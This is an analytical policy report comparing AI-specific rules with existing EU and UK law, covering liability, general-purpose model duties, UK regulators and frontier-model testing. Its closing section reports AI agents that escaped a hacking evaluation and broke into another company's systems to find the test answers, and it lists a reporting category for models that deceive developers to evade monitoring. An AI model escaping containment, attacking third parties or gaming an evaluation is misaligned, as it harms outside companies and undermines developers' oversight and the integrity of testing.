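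Few of the groups that had lobbied on the bill were fully satisfied. DIGITALEUROPE called the result a "missed opportunity" for medical technology, where it said 95% of companies were small or medium-sized. It pointed out that the Commission had itself proposed fixing the medical overlap in December 2025. The consumer organisation BEUC complained that legislators were "removing critical AI systems from the rules" and that the Commission's later decisions could weaken the remaining safeguards.

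Duplication alone does not easily explain why machinery and medical devices were treated differently. Machinery law has specific provisions on machine learning, which was a good reason to regulate AI in machinery under that law rather than the AI Act. But medical device companies faced at least as much overlap in risk management, quality systems and documentation. German industrial lobbying probably had a lot to do with which sector got relief first.

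### What the final law changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which puts the deal into law, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules for products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act. For high-risk uses outside product law, such as hiring, they apply from 2 December 2027.

In one recital, legislators wrote that the AI Act complements the product laws in Annex I "without duplicating them". In another recital of the same text, they wrote that applying the Act together with the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps". Both statements can be true as this report uses the terms "duplication" and "overlap".

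Machines will still have to meet AI requirements after machinery's move to Section B. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documents, logging, oversight, accuracy, security, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The forklift company will probably still have to check its training images, but under machinery law. If so, it cannot save the full cost of complying with the AI Act, whatever DIGITALEUROPE's figure was meant to include.

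This is a sensible way to remove duplication, provided the Commission transfers the duties faithfully and on time. The regulation has no clause that would bring machinery back under the AI Act if the Commission failed to do so. The FRONTIER Act's override of state audit rules has a similar weakness. The Machinery Regulation would still protect workers in the meantime, but without the AI Act's data requirements.

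The transfer may also leave out some duties. The AI Act requires suppliers of AI components, except some open-source ones, to agree in writing to give the maker of a high-risk system the information it needs to comply. That requirement no longer applies to machinery, and it is not on the list of those the Commission must transfer. A small forklift company that buys its vision software from a much larger supplier may find it harder to learn how the software was trained. The list also omits the AI Act's duties for deployers, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system, although workplace safety law partly covers them.

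Medical devices, toys, lifts and other Section A products get a different remedy. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must limit particular AI Act duties for these products by adopting *delegated acts*, which supplement a law on points the legislature has left open. It may do so only where product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Bracy, reporting on the May deal, called these measures "implementing acts", but the adopted text provides for delegated acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the member states' governments can veto a delegated act within three months, or six if they extend the period, but cannot veto an implementing act.

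As written, the conditions address BEUC's objection. The Commission must find an equivalent for each duty it limits, and claims of duplication should have required this from the start. For the scan reader, the Commission could reasonably limit parts of the risk management duty, because device law has a close match. It would find it much harder to justify limiting the data or logging duties.

Several smaller changes remove repeated work with less risk:

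- *Cybersecurity.* An AI system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.
- *Approval of testing bodies.* A notified body can seek approval under the AI Act and a product law through one application, where the product law provides for it. Until it is approved, it may assess AI systems under its existing status if it meets certain conditions, but it must apply by 28 January 2028.
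- *Joint standards.* The Commission must request standards that help manufacturers satisfy the AI Act and product law together.
- *Guidance.* By 1 August 2027 the Commission must explain how companies can combine their risk and quality management under both laws.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, the high-risk rules would still cover a feature that stops a forklift from hitting someone, but usually not one that plans its most efficient route. This change limits the Act's scope, so fewer companies are affected, but it has little to do with duplication.

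## Did other EU law already cover AI liability and general-purpose models?

Product safety law and the AI Act both apply before a product is sold. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives (EU laws that each member state must write into its own national law) that would apply after somebody is hurt. One revised the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue companies that develop or use AI carelessly. Legislators adopted the first in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the second in 2025.

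### The reason for the withdrawal

In February 2025, the Commission announced its decision to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", and it said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It did not call the directive redundant. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble.

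Others did call the proposed AI Liability Directive redundant. In July, Euronews (2024) quoted BSA, a software trade association, as saying the proposal "overlaps significantly" with the revised Product Liability Directive. CCIA Europe, another technology association, thought more liability rules "likely unnecessary". In November, DIGITALEUROPE's *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) called the directive "simply not needed" now that product liability covered software. Bertuzzi's *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* (2024) reported that several governments, led by France, also complained of overlap.

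The European Parliament was divided. Its internal market committee voted 32 to 15 in May 2025 to reject the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. But *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), a study commissioned by the legal affairs committee, had recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and eventually turning it into a regulation on software liability. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline of the file, *AI liability directive*.

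The Commission proposed extending product liability to software on the same day that it proposed the AI Liability Directive, and it described the two as a package. In an updated version of the text, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), it still wrote that they "complement one another". This timing weakens DIGITALEUROPE's argument, because the expansion of product liability was not a later event that made the AI Liability Directive pointless. The two texts also differ a good deal.

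| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Proposed AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show | A defective product caused the damage; no carelessness needed | Somebody's fault, under national law |
| Who can sue | People, not companies | Anyone whom national law lets sue, including companies |
| Whom they can sue | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Anyone at fault, including deployers |
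| Which losses count | Death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use | Any loss that national law compensates |
| Access to evidence | A court orders disclosure during a lawsuit if the claim is plausible | The same for high-risk AI systems, and in some cases before a lawsuit |
| Help with proof | A court may presume the defect, the causal link or both | A court may presume that the fault influenced the AI system's output |

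The AI Liability Directive would have made existing compensation claims easier to prove, without creating any new right to compensation. Anyone who feared a new kind of liability was therefore partly mistaken, but the directive also would not have helped a victim whose national law offered no claim.

### A refused loan and an injured gardener

Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses a self-employed woman a mortgage because its developer trained it on data from very few people with irregular incomes. She borrows elsewhere and pays €6,000 more in interest.

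The revised Product Liability Directive does not entitle her to compensation, however defective the software was. A recital in the Council of the EU's text of the directive excludes liability for "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" when they occur on their own. She has lost money, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property.

The AI Liability Directive could have helped her. Because credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, she could have asked a court to order the bank or the developer to hand over the relevant records if it had refused to give them to her. If the records showed that the developer had broken the AI Act's rules on training data, the court could have presumed that this affected her score. She would still have had to prove that the score caused her loss and that her country's law compensates that kind of loss.

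She might also have lost this help if a loan officer had looked at the score before refusing her. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains Belgium's objection to a recital that excluded harm caused by a human decision when AI only gave advice. Belgium quoted Hacker's warning that this wording "invites circumvention", since a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The exclusion would have mattered because many important decisions pass through a human reviewer.

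Opponents could have made a better argument from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone, requires companies to keep accurate data, and lets people claim compensation for violations. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. On that point, the GDPR protects the woman better than the AI Liability Directive would have. EU equality law would also help if the bank had refused her because of her sex, and it already adjusts the burden of proof, as Czechia pointed out in its comments. But neither law contains the proposal's presumption about faulty training data.

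Suppose a man buys a robot lawnmower in 2027, and it injures him because its software fails to recognise his foot. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised product liability law, he does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If his claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.

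The AI Liability Directive would have added almost nothing to his claim against the manufacturer, because he would have had to prove fault. DIGITALEUROPE was right about cases like his. The directive might have mattered if a landscaping company had been running the mower in a park and ignored the instructions, since product liability applies to the manufacturer and not to the company that used the machine.

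The industry's claim fails the six-question test for the loan applicant, on the questions about people and harm, but nearly passes it for the gardener. Hacker's study recommended that the AI Liability Directive cover losses including discrimination, pure economic loss and damage to professionally used property, according to MediaLaws' summary, *Exploring the AI Liability Directive*. In July 2025, a later study for Parliament found neither directive sufficient for high-risk AI and called for a separate no-fault regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

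The critics were also relying on a law that nobody had yet used. The revised directive covers only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, almost two years after the Commission announced the withdrawal. DIGITALEUROPE said that there had been "no examples where extra legislation is needed", and Czechia also pointed to the lack of cases. That's a fair argument for waiting, but nobody could know yet how well the revised directive worked either.

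### France had a better argument than the trade associations

In its comments, France argued that its own law already did most of what the AI Liability Directive would require. French judges can order a company to produce evidence before a lawsuit begins and can presume a causal link between a fault and the damage. France cited the provisions, so its claim is easy to check, and it seems largely correct for French victims.

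The proposed directive would have duplicated some of French law, but there was less overlap elsewhere. Belgium wrote that its law had no procedure for a potential claimant to obtain evidence in advance, so the directive would have given Belgian victims something new. Denmark wrote that its civil law had no measures to help a victim identify the person responsible, though Denmark expected the AI Act's transparency rules to make this easier.

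Several governments objected instead that the text was too complicated. The presumption covered only the causal link between a company's fault and the software's output, so the victim still had to prove the fault, the damage and that the output caused the damage. Belgium thought legislators should have put specific rules for AI in the Product Liability Directive. Czechia worried that victims would overlook more generous national no-fault rules. These are good reasons to rewrite the proposal, and perhaps to drop it, but they do not show that other law already covered the loan applicant.

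### One bank, several assessments and reports

Companies also complain that the AI Act overlaps with the EU's other digital laws, and a 2025 study for Parliament's industry committee partly supports them. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, by Graux, Garstka and colleagues, found that each law is well targeted individually but that together they create "significant regulatory complexity". According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, GDPR, DMA*, the study identified several redundancies in impact assessments. CADE's *EU AI Act faces complexity test* reports that the study also found possible overlaps with the Data Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

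For example, the GDPR requires the mortgage lender to assess the risks before it processes personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights, such as scoring loan applicants. Article 27 of the AI Act also requires the lender to assess the scoring software's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Both assessments describe what the software does, whom it affects and how the lender will limit the harm.

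Much of that work is the same, and the AI Act's drafters allowed for this in Article 27. If a GDPR assessment already covers part of what the Act requires, the new assessment only has to complement it. A sensible bank would write one document for both. It would have to add some things, such as how people will oversee the software, and notify the authority that supervises AI of the results, whereas most GDPR assessments stay in the company's files. The two duties therefore overlap heavily but are not duplicates. The bank also has time to combine them, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for lending do not apply until December 2027.

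Incident reports are harder to combine. Suppose intruders break into the bank's systems, steal applicants' files and tamper with the scoring software. Under the GDPR, the bank normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. A separate law on the digital resilience of financial firms requires a report to the bank's financial supervisor. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the software's provider may also have to report a serious incident if the tampering led to unlawful discrimination.

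The data protection authority needs to know whose files the intruders took, the financial supervisor whether the bank can keep operating, and the AI authority whether the software treated people unfairly. But all three also need the time of the attack, its cause and the bank's response, and nobody benefits from the bank writing those out three times during an emergency.

The Commission proposed a remedy in November 2025 in the digital omnibus, a wider bill separate from the AI omnibus. Companies would still have to report, but they would file at a single point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass the reports to the right authorities. This is a good answer to real duplication because it removes repeated filing without removing any information. However, the proposed single point would take reports under laws on data protection, network security, financial firms, critical infrastructure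 and electronic identity, but not under the AI Act. The bank's first two reports would go through the single point, but the software provider's report would still go separately.

The digital omnibus is not yet law. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the Council was heading into negotiations with Parliament.

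### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

France's comments on the AI Liability Directive contained another observation, which fits awkwardly with its wish to drop the text. The directive did not cover the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, even though the AI Act had since given them substantial new duties. Three articles contain most of these:

- *Article 53* applies to developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of this.
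- *Article 54* makes developers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it.
- *Article 55* applies only to models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Article 55 does not define how much testing or risk reduction is enough. The Act left that to the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that OpenAI had asked California to recognise. While the Code was being drafted, MediaLaws pointed out that without it nobody could be sure which measures would reduce systemic risks enough.

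The final Code, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes a safety framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and compares the results with those limits. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

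A company can refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but must then show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code also lets developers set many of their own limits, so a permissive company could sign it and accept more risk than a cautious one. The AI Office can challenge a weak framework, but it needs the expertise and the will to do so.

The AI omnibus changed these duties very little. EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the omnibus final approval in June. The Commission's original proposal had left Articles 53 to 55 unchanged, and those articles had applied since August 2025, before the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The proposal's main change for model developers would have put the AI Office, instead of national authorities, in charge of supervising most AI systems whose maker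 also built the underlying model.

### Looking for the same duty in other EU laws

If other EU law already required a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a weapon, Article 55 would be at least partly redundant. Several laws cover closely related subjects.

| EU law | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Assess risks to people whose data a company processes | What a model can help its users do |
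| Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines assess risks such as illegal content and harm to elections | Developers that run no such service |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products find and fix security flaws in them | Whether the product can attack other systems |
| Network security law (NIS2) | Operators of important services protect their own networks | The abilities of models that others might use against them |
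| Export controls on dual-use goods | Obtain a licence to export listed items | Testing, and release inside the EU |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensate people whom a defective product injures | Any duty before the injury |

None of these laws requires a developer to test whether a model can help with weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or whether people could lose control of it. The two cybersecurity laws are the easiest to mistake for duplicates. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a company to secure its product against attackers, but a model that meets this requirement could still be very good at breaking into other systems, such as a hospital's.

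The Digital Services Act is the closest match, because it also requires companies to look for "systemic risks" in advance. Under a recital in the AI Act, if a very large platform has built a model into its service, authorities should presume that the platform's existing risk assessment satisfies the AI Act's corresponding duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This is a reasonable equivalence clause, and its exception preserves the tests for weapons and loss of control.

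So for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, Article 55 filled a gap in EU law.

Article 55 is hard for victims to use. The Commission can fine a developer that skips the required tests, but the money does not go to anyone the model has harmed. Hacker's study proposed that courts should presume a causal link when a developer had broken Article 55 and its model then produced a harmful output, but that proposal lapsed with the directive.

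An injured person would have to rely on the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats a model as a product because it is software. The directive is better for victims than American negligence law in one respect. If a criminal uses a defective model to hurt somebody, the developer's liability is not reduced because the criminal was also to blame. But the victim would have to establish that the model was defective. Courts must presume a defect when a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, but no court has decided whether Article 55 is such a rule.

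The developer would also avoid liability if it proved that, given the state of scientific knowledge at the time, nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence might often be plausible for a new kind of model. The Article 55 evaluations would make it less plausible, because a developer whose own tests had revealed the danger could hardly claim that nobody could have found it.

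## Can Britain's existing regulators cover AI without an AI act?

In Britain, the duplication claim mainly takes the form of government policy. Since 2023, Conservative and Labour governments have relied on existing regulators to deal with AI in their own sectors, much as the US House task force later advised Congress to do. This works fairly well when a regulator already supervises the company using the AI, but much less well for developers of frontier models, because no British regulator is responsible for supervising them.

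### The missing AI bill

The policy began with a white paper in March 2023. The Conservative government relied on existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive rather than creating an AI regulator, BusinessCloud reported. The government asked these bodies to apply five principles. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by the House of Commons science committee, lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

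The principles had no legal force, so regulators could apply them only through powers they already had. A regulator that could not make companies explain their software before the white paper still could not do so afterwards.

In its February 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the government kept the five principles but discussed highly capable general-purpose models separately. Such models are hard to leave to sector regulators because companies in many sectors may use the same one, and the government expected that every country would eventually have to legislate. So even the ministers who designed the policy did not claim that it fully dealt with frontier developers. In a summary of its report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the science committee called the sectoral approach right but advised the next government to be ready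 to legislate if regulators' powers had gaps.

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In its first King's Speech, which sets out plans for legislation, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, according to BusinessCloud, but it announced no bill. During 2025, ministers put off introducing a bill. *The King's Speech 2026*, delivered on 13 May, does not mention AI.

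The speech did include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which became important for AI later in the year, and a Regulating for Growth Bill. The growth bill would create more *sandboxes*, controlled trials in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision. Policy Connect, a think tank, called sandboxes useful but no substitute for legislation. A company that doesn't want a regulator to examine its product can choose not to take part.

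### Lord Holmes's bill and the June debate

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. Neither version became law. The bill would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators without replacing them. It would have required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an officer responsible for its safe and ethical use, and to let accredited auditors examine their systems. Anyone training a model would have had to give the authority a record of the third-party data they used.

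The authority would also have had to look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities and review whether existing laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection were suitable for AI. The bill would therefore have made a public body check the government's assumption that existing regulators and laws could cover AI.

The authority might have duplicated some of the work of the central team that the white paper had promised, which was to monitor AI risks and how well the system handled them. But the authority's duty to look for gaps would have been harder to remove, because only Parliament could have done that, while a minister could disband the team.

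Holmes secured a short debate in the Lords' Grand Committee on 4 June 2026 (Hansard extract in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied, said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". She argued that regulators understand their sectors, the risks to consumers and how companies are using AI. In January the government had written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

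Lloyd made an explicit duplication claim about one proposal, a single AI regulator for legal services. In reply to Lord Thomas, she said it "would risk duplicating existing regulatory functions". This is plausible because the Legal Services Board already oversees the bodies that regulate solicitors and barristers, so a law firm might have to answer to two regulators about the same software. But she was objecting to a new regulator, and a bill can add duties without creating one.

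Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, wanted a bill of that kind. He opposed a single AI regulator too, but supported a short act requiring existing regulators to adopt common principles. When he asked why the government had dropped its commitment to legislate, Lloyd repeated that regulators know their sectors. She added that Britain already regulates AI under laws such as the Online Safety Act and the version of the GDPR it kept after leaving the EU.

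Her answer is a good reason to let a medical regulator deal with AI in hospitals, but it does not explain why Labour had dropped its promise of rules for frontier developers, which belong to no single sector.

### What the lawyers found

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and data, published a legal analysis of the policy by the law firm AWO. Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, said that protecting people takes regulation, strong regulators, rights to redress and realistic ways to enforce those rights (Computer Weekly, *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). The institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a briefing based partly on the analysis, concluded that safeguards for decisions made with AI "don't properly protect people".

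Two invented cases show how much the answer depends on the sector. A bank's software wrongly refuses a man a mortgage. A warehouse's software cuts a diabetic woman's shifts because it counts her blood sugar checks as idle time.

| What protection takes | Mortgage applicant | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Financial rules, equality law and data protection law | Equality law and data protection law |
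| A strong regulator | The Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank and can demand its records | No regulator supervises how employers manage staff so closely |
| A right to redress | Yes, if the bank broke the rules | Yes, if the employer broke the law |
| A realistic way to enforce it | A free complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service | Usually a tribunal claim, if she finds out why she lost the shifts |

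Existing regulators protect the mortgage applicant fairly well, and an AI act that required the bank to keep records and handle complaints might repeat a good deal of financial regulation. The warehouse worker has rights but much less help in using them. The institute argued that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, according to GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation*. The institute recommended an AI ombudsman, which could give workers like her an easier way to complain.

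Some changes to the law since then have weakened Lloyd's argument. In Computer Weekly's article, the critics also complained about a data bill then before Parliament, which would have lifted the ban on many kinds of automated decision and required safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the result. They called this a lower level of protection. That bill lapsed at the 2024 election, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change. So when Lloyd cited the GDPR in 2026, Britain's version restricted automated decisions less than it had when AWO examined it.

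AWO returned to the subject in 2025 with a study of AI assistants that act on a user's behalf. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) reports that the law in England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the conclusion as "insufficient protection". This more cautious wording is easier to defend, because contract, data protection and negligence law still apply to companies that sell such assistants. But someone whose assistant has spent her savings would have to work out which of those laws applies and then probably sue.

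### Powers, staff and money

Regulators also need staff who understand AI. GRIP noted that in 2023 the policy gave them no new resources and no new power to enforce the principles. The February 2024 response added £10 million to build up their expertise. An equal split among the 19 regulators that ministers wrote to in 2026 would give each about £526,000, which might pay for a few specialists for a year.

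Some of the shortfall was in legal powers. In 2024, a House of Lords inquiry into large language models called for some regulators to have powers to investigate and impose sanctions, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Hiring AI experts will not help a regulator much if it cannot investigate or punish a company.

Regulators have since had more money. Lloyd told the Grand Committee about two funds that pay for their pilots and experiments, and said the medicines regulator was developing an AI tool to analyse how heart patients' drugs interact. The tool may help the regulator assess new drugs faster, but it does not give the regulator authority over any more companies.

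### Chatbots and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content. Whether the act also covered chatbots became urgent in early 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to create and share sexualised fake images of women and children. Ofcom could investigate Musk's social media platform, X, because Grok was available there. But Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked sufficient powers to act against the image tool itself, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*.

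Ofcom's explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published soon afterwards, shows that the answer depended on what a chatbot could do.

| What the chatbot does | Covered by the act in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Lets users interact with other users | Yes, like a social media platform |
| Searches several websites or databases to answer | Yes, as a search service |
| Can generate pornography | Yes, under the act's rules on pornography |
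| None of these | No |

Ofcom could use the Online Safety Act against a social network if someone posted a message there encouraging a teenager to harm herself, but not against the maker of a chatbot in the last row that gave her the same message. Many popular chatbots can search the web, which brought them under the act. But images and videos that a chatbot made without searching were generally outside it unless they were pornographic.

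In February, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported. He did not argue that other laws were good enough. The government planned to make the change through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports that by April the government was using amendments to two unrelated bills to seek the power to rewrite significant parts of the act. Parliament would be able to accept or reject the resulting rules but not amend them.

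Critics had good objections to this remedy. Experts told Yan that it could bypass normal parliamentary scrutiny. Lauro Fava, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *'Tailored rules' for AI chatbots 'would add to Online Safety Act complexity'*, thought chatbots would probably need their own rules, which would complicate a law that was already too prescriptive. If he is right that chatbots need their own rules, the existing ones did not cover them properly.

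The remedy fit the government's wider policy because it would give new powers to an existing regulator, but ministers had to ask Parliament for those powers. In June, Lloyd cited the Online Safety Act as a law that already regulates AI. She was right about some chatbots, but the government had announced four months earlier that the Act did not cover others.

### Who can demand a frontier model's test results?

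Suppose an American developer has trained a model that might be able to shut down power stations, and plans to sell access to it in Britain next month. The Information Commissioner could ask how the developer used people's personal data. Ofcom could ask about the risks of any search or social media service the developer ran. If a British company built the model into a diagnostic tool, the medicines regulator could ask the company to show that the tool was safe. None of these regulators could order the developer to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks and hand over the results before release.

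The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the expertise to judge such results. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in October that it had more than 100 technical staff (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Lloyd said in June that the institute had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response to its findings.

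But no statute lets AISI demand a model, see a company's own test results or delay a release. It depends on developers to cooperate, and they have not always done so. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs reported in May 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models.

AISI's access was in question again in 2026. Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent recent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He reported success: AISI was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Still, an agency with a legal right to test any model sold in Britain would have negotiated from a stronger position.

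In November a Commons committee examined the whole system in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" but wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Of the ten gaps it listed, several match duties or powers in American bills:

- No law gives officials access to models before release.
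- Developers need not have their safety claims independently verified.
- Developers do not have to report serious incidents.
- Officials have no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, and warned that no single approach would be enough. It did not want to replace existing law. Under the six-question test, Britain's older laws cover some of the same people and harms, but they do not produce safety information about a frontier model before its release.

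### Copyright law as an AI safety law

At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, Narayan tried to fill this gap with copyright law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said Britain lacked the necessary energy and data centres, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

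John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan had overstated the position. Training a model on other people's work without permission can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the owners. A developer can train lawfully by using its own material or paying for licences.

Copyright law also addresses a different harm. A developer that had paid for every book and article in its training data could still build a model that helps people make weapons, and a copyright owner who sued could not force the developer to test for that. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. If Narayan was right that Britain lacks the infrastructure for frontier training, nearly all the frontier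 models sold there will be trained abroad.

### Would a law cost Britain its early access?

By December ministers were making a different argument. In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He feared that such a duty might lead Britain to lose access to frontier models. Officials also worried that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get it.

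Reynolds's argument depends on the duty being new. If existing regulators could already demand these tests, a law requiring them would give developers no further reason to leave. He could still be right about the harm to Britain if they did leave, because the country depends on foreign models for much of its cyber defence, and officials would know less than they do now if AISI lost its access.

The available figures offer him modest support. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI act, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. The gap of four percentage points is a better guide to the effect of stricter European rules, of which the EU's AI Act is only one. Liam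 Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

The government has not ruled out legislation. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, though no British law let him enforce that.

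A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment would help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith, who opposes the amendment, thinks it would go much further. On Smith's reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier, and the government could inspect the developer and require it to test the model. MPs were still voting on the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

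If Smith is right, the clause could give Britain its first legal power to make a frontier developer test a model. But ministers would first have to write the necessary rules, and the power would apply to a model only if an essential service used it. A developer might therefore be able to release a new model before the power applied to it.

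## Which laws applied when AI models under test broke into another company's systems?

Until the summer of 2026, anyone comparing a frontier AI bill with existing law had to use a hypothetical accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

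Several older laws dealt with parts of this event. None of them clearly required OpenAI to tell an American official about it.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

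- *Weights.* Someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or is injured.
- *Catastrophe.* More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage exceeds $1 billion.
- *Loss of control.* A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- *Deception.* A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

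The first three categories did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. "Loss of control" fairly describes what happened at OpenAI, but under these laws it counts only if somebody is injured. A developer might likewise not have to report it if a foreign government stole the weights of an unreleased model.

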